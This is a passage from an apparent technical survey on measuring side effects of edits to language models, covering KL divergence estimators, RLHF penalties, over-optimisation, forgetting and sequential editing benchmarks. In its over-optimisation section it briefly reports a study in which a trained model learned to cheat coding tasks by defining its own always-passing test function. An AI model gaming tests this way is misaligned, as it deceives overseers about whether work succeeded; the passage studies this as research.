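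The Eiffel Tower table illustrates this if we take the edited model as $\pi_\theta$, the unedited one as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta=1$. If the edited model writes "London", the penalty is ln(0.35/0.05) = 1.95. If it writes "Paris", the penalty is ln(0.60/0.90) = −0.41, which is a small bonus. The average penalty, weighted by how often the edited model writes each word, is 0.438 nats, the same as the divergence calculated earlier with the edited model first.

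The reward model usually scores a response once, at the end, while the penalty applies at every token. The sum of the penalties over a response, averaged over responses generated by the model in training, equals $\beta$ times the sequence divergence. The penalty therefore measures divergence over whole responses written by the model itself, rather than at a single position.

When the KL penalty in RLHF is computed with the trained model first, it puts little weight on responses that the reference model used to give and the trained model no longer does. It also covers only the prompts used in training. The reference itself can change between rounds of training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses the supervised model as the reference in the first round and the previous round's checkpoint in each later round. The model can therefore stay close to its reference in every round and still end up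 far from the original. Even with a fixed reference, a small penalty does not rule out harmful changes in behaviour.

### The measures side by side

The table gives the order of the two models only for KL divergences, where it affects the result. "Unedited" and "edited" also refer to the models before and after steering or RLHF.

| Measure | What it compares | Positions | Prompts | Order | Reference |
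|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood score and magnitude | Probabilities of the old and new answers | The answer | Neighbourhood prompts | – | Dataset's answer |
| Strict accuracy | The generated answer, word for word | Whole answer | Locality questions | – | Dataset's answer |
| Teacher-forced token match | Top predictions | Every token of a supplied answer | Locality questions or neighbourhood prompts | – | Dataset's answer or unedited model, depending on the paper |
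| Neighbourhood KL | Whole next-token distribution | Just after the prompt | Neighbourhood prompts, with or without the edited statement | Unedited first | Unedited model |
| Top-k overlap | The k likeliest tokens | Just after the prompt | Locality questions or neighbourhood prompts | – | Unedited model |
| Retain probability and truth ratio | Probabilities of right and wrong answers | Every token of supplied answers | Retain set, real authors, world facts | – | Dataset's answers |
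| Retain ROUGE-L | Words shared with the reference answer | Whole answer, freely generated | Retain set, real authors, world facts | – | Dataset's answer |
| Retain-set KL | Whole next-token distribution | Every token of a supplied text | Retain set | Unedited first in *TOFU*, edited first in Ren and colleagues | Unedited model |
| Steering KL | Whole next-token distribution | Each token of the response in *Steering Externalities* | Harmless requests, sometimes harmful ones | Check in each paper | Unedited model |
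| Benchmark accuracy | Number of correct answers | The answer | General benchmarks | – | Answer key |
| RLHF penalty | Log-probability of each generated token | Every token of a freely generated response | Training prompts | Edited first | Usually the supervised model, sometimes the previous checkpoint |

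## From one position to the whole response

A model that writes a 500-token answer makes 500 predictions, and a single-position divergence compares only one of them. The sequence divergence compares whole responses by summing the next-token divergences at every position, but its value depends on which model writes the text before each prediction.

### The chain rule

A model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it, including the token that ends the response. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the two models, $y$ a response to some fixed prompt, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ everything before that token. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

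$$\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}=\sum_{t}\ln\frac{P(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{Q(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

The sequence divergence is the average of the left side over the responses that $P$ writes. On the right side, we can take this average in two steps. First, hold $y_{<t}$ fixed and average over the next token, which gives the ordinary next-token divergence after that text. Then average over all the texts that $P$ might have written up to that point. The result is the chain rule:

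$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, write the same result as a sum over all possible prefixes, each weighted by its probability under $P$. Because the prefixes come from the first model, $P$, swapping the models changes both the texts on which they are compared and the formula at each position.

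Suppose the answer in the Eiffel Tower example has two words. If the first word is "Paris", "Rome" or "Oslo", the edited and unedited models make identical predictions for the second. If it is "London", the edited model continues with text about the Thames while the unedited model tends to correct itself, and the divergence between their predictions is 2 nats in either order.

| Source of the first word | Model first in the divergence | First word | Second word | Total (nats) |
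|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | Unedited | 0.268 | 0.05 × 2 = 0.100 | 0.368 |
| Edited model | Edited | 0.438 | 0.35 × 2 = 0.700 | 1.138 |
| Tester supplies "Paris" | Unedited | 0.268 | 0 | 0.268 |
| Tester supplies "London" | Unedited | 0.268 | 2 | 2.268 |

The last two rows use teacher forcing on a fixed text. Neither total is a sequence divergence, because a sequence divergence averages over texts the model generates, while each of these totals uses a single text chosen by the tester. When "Paris" is supplied, the test never reaches the point where the models disagree most.

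If the unedited model wrote the supplied texts by sampling from its own probabilities, teacher forcing both models on those texts is a good way to estimate the KL divergence with the unedited model first. The estimate is no longer valid when the text comes from elsewhere, such as Wikipedia or a dataset's reference answers. According to the documentation of PyTorch, whose software library includes a standard estimator of this kind, the result on such text is still a non-negative measure of difference but estimates neither KL divergence. The same problem arises if a tester samples at a low temperature, which favours likely tokens, and then scores the text with the unadjusted probabilities.

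### Small differences, rare harms and late departures

Suppose the KL divergence $D$ between two models is 0.01 nats at each of 500 positions. The total variation distance between the models is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by $\sqrt{D/2}$. At one position the bound is $\sqrt{0.005}$, or about 0.07, so no set of next tokens can gain or lose more than about seven percentage points of probability.

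Over the whole response, the divergence is 5 nats. Pinsker's inequality then gives a limit of 1.58, which is useless because the distance can't exceed 1. A tighter inequality for large divergences, $\sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$, gives a limit of 0.997. The true distance may be lower, but it can come close to this limit. If the small differences at the 500 positions are independent, somebody who knew both models' probabilities could tell which model wrote a response about 94% of the time, compared with at most 54% from one token.

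A rare harm has the opposite problem. Imagine that an edit raises the probability of a harmful continuation at one position from 0.0001 to 0.01 and shrinks everything else in proportion. With the unedited model first, the divergence is

$$0.0001\,\ln\frac{0.0001}{0.01}+0.9999\,\ln\frac{0.9999}{0.99}\approx 0.0095$$

This divergence is smaller than the one at a single position in the previous example, yet over a million conversations the expected number of harmful continuations rises from 100 to 10,000. Putting the edited model first in the divergence raises it to 0.036 nats, which is still easy to overlook. Summing over positions doesn't make the harm easier to detect either. If the models agree everywhere else, the sequence divergence is also 0.0095 nats, and if harmless rewording adds 5 nats, the harm accounts for about 0.2% of the total.

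The whole-response measure is most useful when the models' predictions first differ late in the response. Suppose a user asks for a two-week tour of Europe's monuments, and the two models make identical predictions for 299 tokens. At token 300 they name the city of the Eiffel Tower, with the probabilities from the table in the first section. Comparing their next-token predictions right after the prompt gives exactly zero, while the sequence divergence is at least 0.268 nats. Many papers report an average per token, and over 500 tokens, 0.268 nats averages to about 0.0005 per token. The sequence divergence can also be smaller when fewer responses mention the tower. If only one itinerary in ten includes it, token 300 contributes 0.027 nats.

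### Estimating the divergence from samples

Testers have several ways to estimate the sequence divergence from sampled responses. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three formulas that need only each model's probability for the sampled text. With $y$ sampled from $P$ and $r=Q(y)/P(y)$, they are

$$k_1=-\ln r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln r)^2,\qquad k_3=(r-1)-\ln r$$

The average of $k_1$ is the KL divergence by definition, but individual values can be negative. $k_2$ is never negative, and its average is close to the divergence when the models are similar. $k_3$ is $k_1$ plus $r-1$. The average of $r$ under $P$ is 1, so adding $r-1$ doesn't change the average. Since $\ln r$ never exceeds $r-1$, $k_3$ is never negative.

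Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, single values of $k_1$ had a standard deviation 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. When the true divergence was 0.5, $k_2$ was 25% too high on average, and $k_3$ looked like the best choice.

$k_3$ can do much worse on language models. Amini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model that writes film reviews to write positive ones, then estimated the KL divergence between the trained and original models, with the trained model first. They used 512 prompts and drew 4,000 responses to each. With one response per prompt, $k_1$ gave an average of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while $k_3$ gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The trained model occasionally wrote a negative review that the original would have been far more likely to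 write, which made $r$ enormous. In theory, $k_3$ is still correct on average, and Amini and colleagues attribute its lower average here to numerical instability.

Their own estimator follows from the chain rule. It uses each sampled response only as a series of prefixes, computes the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at every position, and adds these up. This is called Rao–Blackwellisation. The result is unbiased, never negative and never more variable than $k_1$. In the film-review test its standard deviation was 0.11, so it needs roughly half as many samples for the same precision. It takes little extra computation but needs every next-token probability, which many commercial interfaces do not provide.

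For the first word of the Eiffel Tower example, ten samples from the unedited model will all be "Paris" about a third of the time. $k_1$ then gives 0.405 and $k_3$ gives 0.072, while the exact calculation gives the correct value, 0.268, whichever words are sampled.

The simple estimator is most misleading when harms are rare. If an edit raises the probability of the harmful continuation from 0.0001 to 0.01, there is a 37% chance that 100 responses drawn from the edited model will not contain it. In that case, $k_1$ averages −0.01, although the true divergence is 0.036, and a tester could easily mistake the result for noise around zero. The exact calculation avoids this error provided that the samples reach the position where the harm might begin. If only one response in 10,000 reaches that position, 100 samples will almost certainly miss it, and no estimator can correct for that.

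All of these estimators have a negligible noise floor. When the two models are identical, $r$ is always 1, so the estimate is zero apart from rounding error, whichever texts are sampled.

### The penalty as a limit on over-optimisation

Developers have used the RLHF penalty for years, so RLHF provides the largest body of evidence on whether limiting the sequence divergence also limits the damage.

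The classic study is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they had a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then trained a language model to please the smaller ones. The score from the large "gold" model first rose and then fell, even as the score from the small model kept improving. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

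$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its training data. A similar formula, $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, described best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it still held at 10. *Direct preference optimisation* and related methods, which skip the separate reward model, fit the reinforcement-learning curve too, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the gold score.

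So for a given training method, the divergence is a good guide to when further training starts to do harm, but this guide does not carry over between methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling to achieve similar results, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the two. They also point out that a tiny, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially while keeping the KL divergence small, as happens in the rare-harm example.

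At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty's effect resembled stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings, but a recent experiment on coding tasks is consistent with it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty learned to cheat by defining its own test function that always passes, and did so in up to 49.8% of responses. A stronger KL penalty reduced the cheating, but mostly by preventing the model from learning much at all, and the model's accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's.

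*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports a better result for the KL penalty. In its RLHF test, a large reward model again supplied the true score. The starting model scored 16.37. After training, it scored 9.16 without a penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty. However, 16.81 is the result for the best penalty strength, and finding that strength required the true score, which a developer does not have.

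Theory also shows how the penalty can fail completely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a reward model whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so. Suppose a model learns to produce, with probability $\alpha$, a response that used to have probability $q$. When $\alpha$ is small but much larger than $q$, the cost is approximately

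$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{q}$$

If one in every 1,000 of the trained model's responses is one that the reward model overrates by at least 1,000 points, the average reward rises by about a point or more. When the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, the original model had a one-in-a-million probability of giving such a response, and the trained model's divergence from it is about 0.006 nats. When the chance is $e^{-t}$, the divergence is about 0.99 nats. With heavy-tailed errors, as in the first case, choosing larger errors less often shrinks the divergence towards zero, so the average reward can grow without limit while the answers get no better.

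The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined mostly looked light-tailed, so this warning applies more to future reward models than to those two. KL does guard against gibberish. Their search for high-scoring strings found a nonsense string with a log-probability of about −1,340 under the original chat model. Producing it just 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by less than 0.03 points. A KL penalty therefore discourages gibberish much more strongly than a fluent harmful sentence that the original model already writes now and then.

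Laidlaw and colleagues propose two changes to the penalty. The first is to penalise differences in occupancy, which is how often a system ends up in each situation, instead of differences in its choices within each situation. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the original policy's choices but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. With the usual KL penalty, the score was −73.4 (in thousands, where higher is better), no better than the original policy's −72.6. With an occupancy penalty, it was −47.6. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for multi-turn conversations and tool use.

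The second change replaces KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages $Q(y)/P(y)-1$ over the edited model's responses, where $P$ is the unedited model and $Q$ the edited one. This penalises large increases in rare behaviour much more heavily than KL does. In the RLHF test it scored 16.94, against 16.81 for KL, but the KL results varied by 0.27 across five runs, so the improvement is small compared with the noise.

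### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Over-optimisation concerns the quality that training was meant to improve. The boldest claim about side effects on other abilities comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They used either supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, then measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. Both methods could learn the new task, but supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting.

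The KL divergence on prompts from the *new* task, with the unedited model as the first argument, predicted the forgetting. This is surprising, because those are the prompts where the model is supposed to change. It would also be convenient, since a tester wouldn't need to guess which old abilities might suffer. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

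In a much smaller network that learned to sort digits into odd and even, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. KL divergence with the edited model as the first argument explained 93%, total variation 80%, and various measures of change in weights or activations between 34% and 58%. To test the explanation directly, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would move the small network least and trained it on those with supervised fine-tuning. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

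Other groups have found a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also saw less forgetting with reinforcement learning, in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. But across 18 combinations of model, method and task, the correlation was only 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. A Qwen model fine-tuned on its own correct answers had a KL of 25.0 nats on an instruction-following task and lost 3.0 points on other tasks. On a general-knowledge task, it had a KL of 3.0 nats and lost 14.0 points. The correlation may be weak partly because it pools tasks with KL values on very different scales, since those on an arithmetic task ran into the hundreds.

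Chen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, and forgetting hardly changed except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own current answers. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) supports this with a simplified model that represents old and new behaviour as two separate peaks. In this model, imitating only new data eventually removes the old peak, while reinforcement learning towards a target that includes the old behaviour barely disturbs it.

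The results from 2026 are mixed. *GFT* (2026) reports the expected ranking, with supervised fine-tuning showing both the largest divergence and the most forgetting, but a ranking of a few methods is weak support for a general law. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that KL correlated with forgetting when training made random changes to the weights and kept the ones that helped. It found no correlation when the models were trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps because they forgot so little.

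*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) provides a more serious counterexample. They used the same size of Qwen model and similar science questions, but ran reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning. The final model had moved further from the original than the supervised one had, yet it had forgotten less. They measured KL on the tasks where forgetting might occur, so this result does not directly contradict a law about KL on the new task. It is arguably a bigger problem for testers, because they usually compare models on such retained tasks. But the study covers only one model and one training sequence.

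If divergence caused forgetting, penalising it ought to prevent forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tried this while teaching models new facts from synthetic news or biomedical documents. These are some of the benchmark scores before and after:

| Model and documents | Ability | Before | Plain fine-tuning | With KL penalty |
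|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, news | Mathematics | 37.2 | 23.9 | 36.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, biomedical | Mathematics | 37.2 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, biomedical | Coding | 78.7 | 73.8 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, news | Following instructions | 85.3 | 68.1 | 64.9 |

The penalty almost eliminated the loss in mathematics for one model on one set of documents, but had no effect on it for the same model on the other set. A large divergence is a reasonable prompt to look for forgetting, but the evidence does not support treating a small one as proof that there is none. All of these studies measured benchmark scores, not changes in honesty or other conduct.

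### Rewording and harm

The sequence divergence includes differences that appear late in a response and small differences that add up, but it still weighs every change by probability alone. Suppose a model began its answers in two equally good ways, each half the time, and after an edit it uses one of them 90% of the time. With the edited model as the first argument, the divergence is 0.368 nats, ten times the value for the hundredfold rise in the harmful continuation. The chi-squared divergence reverses the ranking, giving 0.64 for the rewording and 0.98 for the harmful continuation. But it would also give 0.98 for a harmless catchphrase that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01.

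A low enough sequence divergence does provide a guarantee. Grouping responses into "harmful" and "harmless" can only reduce the divergence, so the total sets a ceiling on how common the harmful ones can have become. For a harm that the unedited model produced in 0.01% of its responses to a prompt, the ceilings with the edited model first are:

| Sequence divergence (nats) | Highest possible frequency of the harm |
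|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.08% |
| 0.01 | 0.38% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 62% |

Real edits will usually be much safer than this, because most of the divergence will come from harmless changes. But the guarantee is useful only when the divergence is very low, and ordinary training produces far more. The GPT-2 model that learned to write positive film reviews diverged by 6.76 nats, which would allow the harm to appear in almost 80% of responses.

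For an edit of that size, the breakdown by position is more useful than the total. The chain rule gives a figure for each token in a sampled response, so a tester can find where the models differ most and read the text there. Reading only the largest differences is not enough, because a rare harm may add too little to stand out.

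## Choosing the prompts and the number of edits to test

A measurement of side effects covers only the prompts tested. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* tests a method that stops a model from reciting a memorised passage by making some of the passage's tokens less likely. After separate edits to OLMo-7B, predictions on random text hardly changed, with an average KL divergence of 0.0004 nats, and scores on three benchmarks changed by less than 0.4 percentage points. But on other texts where a suppressed token was the right continuation, the edited model got wrong 19% of the predictions that the unedited model had got right.

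Random text rarely requires the tokens that an edit suppressed, so a random sample mostly misses this damage. Testers therefore need to choose some prompts that are related to the edit and others that represent ordinary use.

### Other facts about the same subject

In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on invented facts, each linking two of 200 entities by one of 50 relations. The models learned about 99% of the facts, and the researchers then changed single facts with ROME. The edited models kept their answers for at least 99% of the facts with the same relation but a different subject, but for only 17% to 57% of the other facts about the edited subject, depending on the model.

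ROME edits a fact by adding a matrix $\Delta W=\Lambda a^{\top}$ to one layer's weights, where $a$ is calculated from the edited subject's key and $\Lambda$ is the change needed to produce the new answer. For any other fact with key $k$, the layer's output shifts by $\Lambda(a^{\top}k)$, so the shift depends on how strongly $k$ overlaps with $a$. Facts about the same subject have similar keys, so the edit is likely to affect them too.

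CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts keep the relation and change the subject. If large models behave like these small ones, the standard prompts for testing ROME cover the facts it damages least. The usual two-answer comparison also understates the damage. In one 12-layer model, the original answer remained more likely than the inserted one for 82% of the same-subject facts, but remained the model's top answer for only 25%.

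Edits to well-connected subjects did more damage. Takahashi and colleagues built one set of facts in which a few entities had many connections and most had few, as in real-world knowledge. In that set, the rank correlation between a subject's number of connections and the loss of accuracy was 0.82 to 0.94, probably in part because a subject with more facts has more to lose. In a second set, where connections were spread more evenly, the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.33.

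Among facts about the edited subject, the damaged ones tended to have relations that the model represented similarly to the edited relation. The representations of their answers also moved further for a given change in the subject's representation. Takahashi and colleagues also report that the damaged facts had answers in crowded regions of the model's representation space, but most of those differences are small, and one of the six models shows the reverse.

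These models were tiny, and each entity was a single token. Results from small models also may not hold for larger ones. In *“Why” Has the Least Side Effect on Model Editing* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), successive MEMIT edits reduced GPT-2 XL's general ability straight to its lowest level, while the larger LLaMA-2 7B declined in two stages.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a real model, though for unlearning rather than fact editing. Its test, SUITE, takes questions about knowledge the model should retain and sorts them by their connection to the forgotten topic. One topic is the 1986 Challenger disaster. Related questions are divided into 16 tiers. The closest tier covers the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight, and later tiers cover other shuttles, other accidents and other space missions. Separate groups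 cover questions that share a word with the topic (the depth of Challenger Deep), questions that share its phrasing (how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres) and general knowledge.

They applied several unlearning methods to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using training data from an earlier benchmark. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly for the unedited model and three of the methods:

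| Questions | Unedited | NPO | RMU | JensUn++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 86.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 | 87.0 |
| The shuttle itself | 44.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Closely related topics, new questions | 36.0 | 20.8 | 37.6 | 32.0 |
| Closely related topics, questions used in training | 27.7 | 76.5 | 26.1 | 24.1 |
| More distant topics | 47.6 | 38.0 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Shared words | 70.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
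| Shared phrasing | 36.0 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 36.0 |

As with *TOFU*, general-knowledge questions alone would have missed the damage, even though two of the three methods had wiped out everything the model could answer about the shuttle. (The shuttle group is small. Every score in it is a multiple of four, which suggests 25 questions.)

In the NPO column, the model's accuracy nearly tripled on the retain questions used in training but fell by two fifths on new questions about equally close topics. Whoever makes an edit should therefore test it on questions they did not use to train or tune it.

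### Shared answers

The controls in *Output Vector Editing* are a good example of how to test whether an edit has damaged a word rather than a fact. For each edit, the researchers listed the tokens that any of the compared methods had targeted. They searched 30,011 sentences for places where one of those tokens came next, and kept the places where the unedited model was most confident of the token, up to 20 per token. They left out sentences that shared a six-token sequence with the memorised passage, since the edit was meant to affect those. They also counted only the places where the unedited model's top prediction was right, because an edit can't preserve knowledge the model never had. This left 35,065 controls across 632 edits, the same for every method.

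In one of the worst cases, the text was a list of law firms ending in "Mishcon", and the right next word was "de", as in Mishcon de Reya. The unedited model gave "de" a probability of about 0.93. An edit to stop an unrelated passage reduced that to effectively zero.

Each edit also faced 20 random contexts, scored by KL divergence. For 100 of the edits, the researchers added 100 Wikipedia texts and 200 questions from each of three benchmarks. They compared their method at two strengths, with at most five or 20 changes to the weights per passage, with an earlier method called REVS. The results for two models show why a tester needs both kinds of prompt:

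| Model and method | Same-answer predictions broken (%) | KL on random text (nats) | Largest benchmark change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, up to 5 changes | 19.31 | 0.0004 | −0.34 |
| OLMo-7B, up to 20 changes | 53.34 | 0.0023 | −0.55 |
| OLMo-7B, REVS | 4.06 | 0.0001 | −0.20 |
| Llama2-7B, up to 20 changes | 15.96 | 0.0148 | −0.15 |
| Llama2-7B, REVS | 12.38 | 1.0619 | −8.77 |

On OLMo-7B, the same-answer controls reveal damage that the broad tests barely detect. On Llama2-7B, REVS looks slightly safer than the 20-change edit on these controls, but it causes about 70 times as much divergence on random text and a real loss of ability on the benchmarks.

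### Growing distance from the edit

Between the edited topic and general knowledge there is a large middle ground. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measure it automatically. Their program takes a topic, finds Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from it, and has a language model write five multiple-choice questions from each article. If $U$ is accuracy, $\theta$ the unedited model, $\theta'$ the edited one and $c$ the target topic, the side effect at distance $x$ is the average loss over all topics $c'$ at that distance:

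$$R(x)=\mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c,c')=x}\big[U(\theta,c')-U(\theta',c')\big]$$

The researchers built 352,961 questions around 584 topics from a benchmark of hazardous biology and tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct. The result is a curve of accuracy against distance from the target instead of a single score. Accuracy fell most near the target and recovered with distance for nearly all the methods, but at different rates. Earlier work had tested the same unlearned models on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and reported little loss.

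Distance here is measured by the similarity between numerical representations of the articles. People mostly agreed with the rankings that the same search system produced. When shown one close and one distant topic, they picked the closer one 85% to 97% of the time, but they did no better than chance when both were distant. The nearest articles still need sorting by hand. The neighbours of the 2001 anthrax attacks include "Anthrax weaponization", which an unlearning method should presumably remove, and the neighbours of Agent Orange include the blood orange, which is unrelated.

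In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) asked whether a tester can predict the damage before making the edit. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten topics, drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and unlearned each set separately. They measured damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token of a supplied text. A perplexity of 17 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens.

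Unlearning does less damage on passages that are less related to the forgotten ones, but the damage still extends to other topics. Gradient ascent, a crude method that trains the model to do worse on the forget set, raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 5.20-fold on the forgotten passages, 3.80-fold on others from the same topic and 2.42-fold on different topics. The order was the same for all six combinations of model and method, but the two gentler methods raised perplexity on the forgotten passages by only 5% to 65%.

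Perplexity is an indirect measure of lost knowledge. Su and colleagues checked the gradient-ascent results with multiple-choice questions written from the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forgotten passages, 3.6 on passages about the same topic and 2.9 on passages about different topics. Perplexity had risen in the same order, but it more than tripled on the same-topic passages, where accuracy fell by less than four points. The check covers only one model and one method.

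To predict the damage, they fitted regressions to 80 features of the forget and test texts, such as length, variety of vocabulary and similarity. They predicted the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\ln(\text{perplexity after}/\text{before, test set})}{\ln(\text{perplexity after}/\text{before, forget set})}$$

which is 0 if the test set is unharmed and 1 if it suffers as much as the forget set. The strongest predictor was the distance between the average representations of the two sets, with closer sets suffering more. On Llama, this one comparison gave rank correlations with the real damage of 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for a third method, UNDIAL. All 80 features gave 0.54, 0.56 and 0.59. Elsewhere, Su and colleagues report correlations of 0.86 or more for UNDIAL on both models, apparently under the same protocol, so it is unclear how well the full predictor works. It is still reasonable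 to use similarity to decide where to put most of the prompts. It would be unwise to skip the distant topics, since they were damaged too.

### Why many edits fail when each one passes

Researchers often make one edit, score it, restore the original weights and go on to the next. A deployed model keeps all its edits. *Output Vector Editing* therefore also reports what happened when OLMo-7B kept 100 edits, applied in three different orders. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text started at 16.59 and rose by these amounts:

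| Method | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 changes per edit | 1.51 | 107.65 | 49.47 |
| Up to 20 changes per edit | 8.14 | 747.42 | 9.94 |
| REVS | 2.47 | 2.60 | 1.24 |

The same 100 edits either left the model almost as good as before or ruined it, depending on their order. After 50 edits, the average rise for the five-change version was only 1.30, so a test that stopped there would have shown no sign of the collapse. Testing three orders is enough to show that the method is unstable, but not to estimate how often it fails.

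Other methods can fail much sooner. When Pan and colleagues used MEMIT to update LLaMA-2 7B with facts from the news, one at a time, the model's average accuracy on science questions fell to around 50% after five edits. It dropped again later, but editing several facts at once delayed that second drop.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the accumulation for ROME, MEMIT and other methods that solve a least-squares problem. Such an edit changes a layer's weight matrix from $W$ to $W+UV^{\top}$. The columns of $V$, called right vectors, are the directions in the layer's input to which the edit responds, and $U$ determines what it adds to the output. If $z$ is the layer's input for an unrelated fact, the output for that fact changes by

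$$UV^{\top}z,\qquad\text{with}\qquad \|UV^{\top}z\|\le\|U\|\,\|V^{\top}z\|$$

The unrelated fact is certain to be safe only if $z$ is orthogonal to every right vector, which the method does not guarantee. After a single ROME edit, the right vector is short, with an average length of about 2.8, so the disturbance is usually too small to change an answer. Locality on ZsRE was 98.39%, and removing the KL term, which is meant to protect other knowledge, lowered it only to 98.28%.

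Each new edit starts from a model that earlier edits have altered. The method calculates the new right vector from that model's activations, so any growth in them carries over into the vector and then into the edit. In Gu and colleagues' simulation of successive MEMIT edits, the right vectors grew far longer than 64, the typical length of an activation in a healthy model. A tighter limit on the size of each edit slowed the growth but did not stop it. ROME's right vectors grew the least.

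An edit can leave a handful of inputs exactly unchanged, provided that the edited fact's input is not a weighted sum of them. Protecting everything the model knows is harder, because the inputs for that knowledge fill nearly all the available directions. Gu and colleagues also argue that no least-squares edit can both succeed and protect other knowledge, which goes too far. They added a penalty for disturbing five chosen entities, and ROME failed to converge within 1,000 steps once the penalty was strong enough.

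The Eiffel Tower example shows how testing one edit at a time can miss a disturbance that accumulates. The unedited model gives Paris a probability of 0.90 and London 0.05. Suppose each of many unrelated edits multiplies the odds of London by $e^{0.05}$, or about 1.05. London overtakes Paris only at the 58th edit, so a check of the top answer detects nothing before then. Measuring the KL divergence doesn't help much either if the tester restores the weights after each edit. Each edit then produces a divergence of about 0.00006 nats, and 58 of these add up to only 0.0035. If the edits are left in place, the divergence after 58 is 0.475 nats, because it grows roughly with the square of the number of small shifts in the same direction. Edits that push in random directions would partly cancel out.

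A tester should therefore apply each new edit to the current model and compare the result with both the model just before that edit and the original model. For a planned batch, the checkpoints in *Output Vector Editing* (1, 10, 25, 50 and 100 edits) are a sensible start. The tester should also try the edits in several orders and test some edits beyond the planned number.

### Rewording the edited fact

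Gu and colleagues also looked for side effects after a single edit. In one example, they edited a model to answer that the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams. The edit scored 100% for both success and locality. But when they asked about Thompson's teammate Stephen Curry, the edited model wrote that Curry had won the 2019 championship with the Toronto Raptors.

Their test asks about the edited fact in six ways and samples five answers to each. A separate model turns every answer into a vector that represents its meaning. One score is the average distance of the answers from the centre of their group of five, which measures how much the answers to one wording vary. The other is the average distance between the centres of the six groups, which measures how much the answer depends on the wording. The total uncertainty $U$ is the mean of the two scores, and the reported figure is

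$$\Delta U=\frac{U_{\text{after}}-U_{\text{before}}}{U_{\text{before}}}$$

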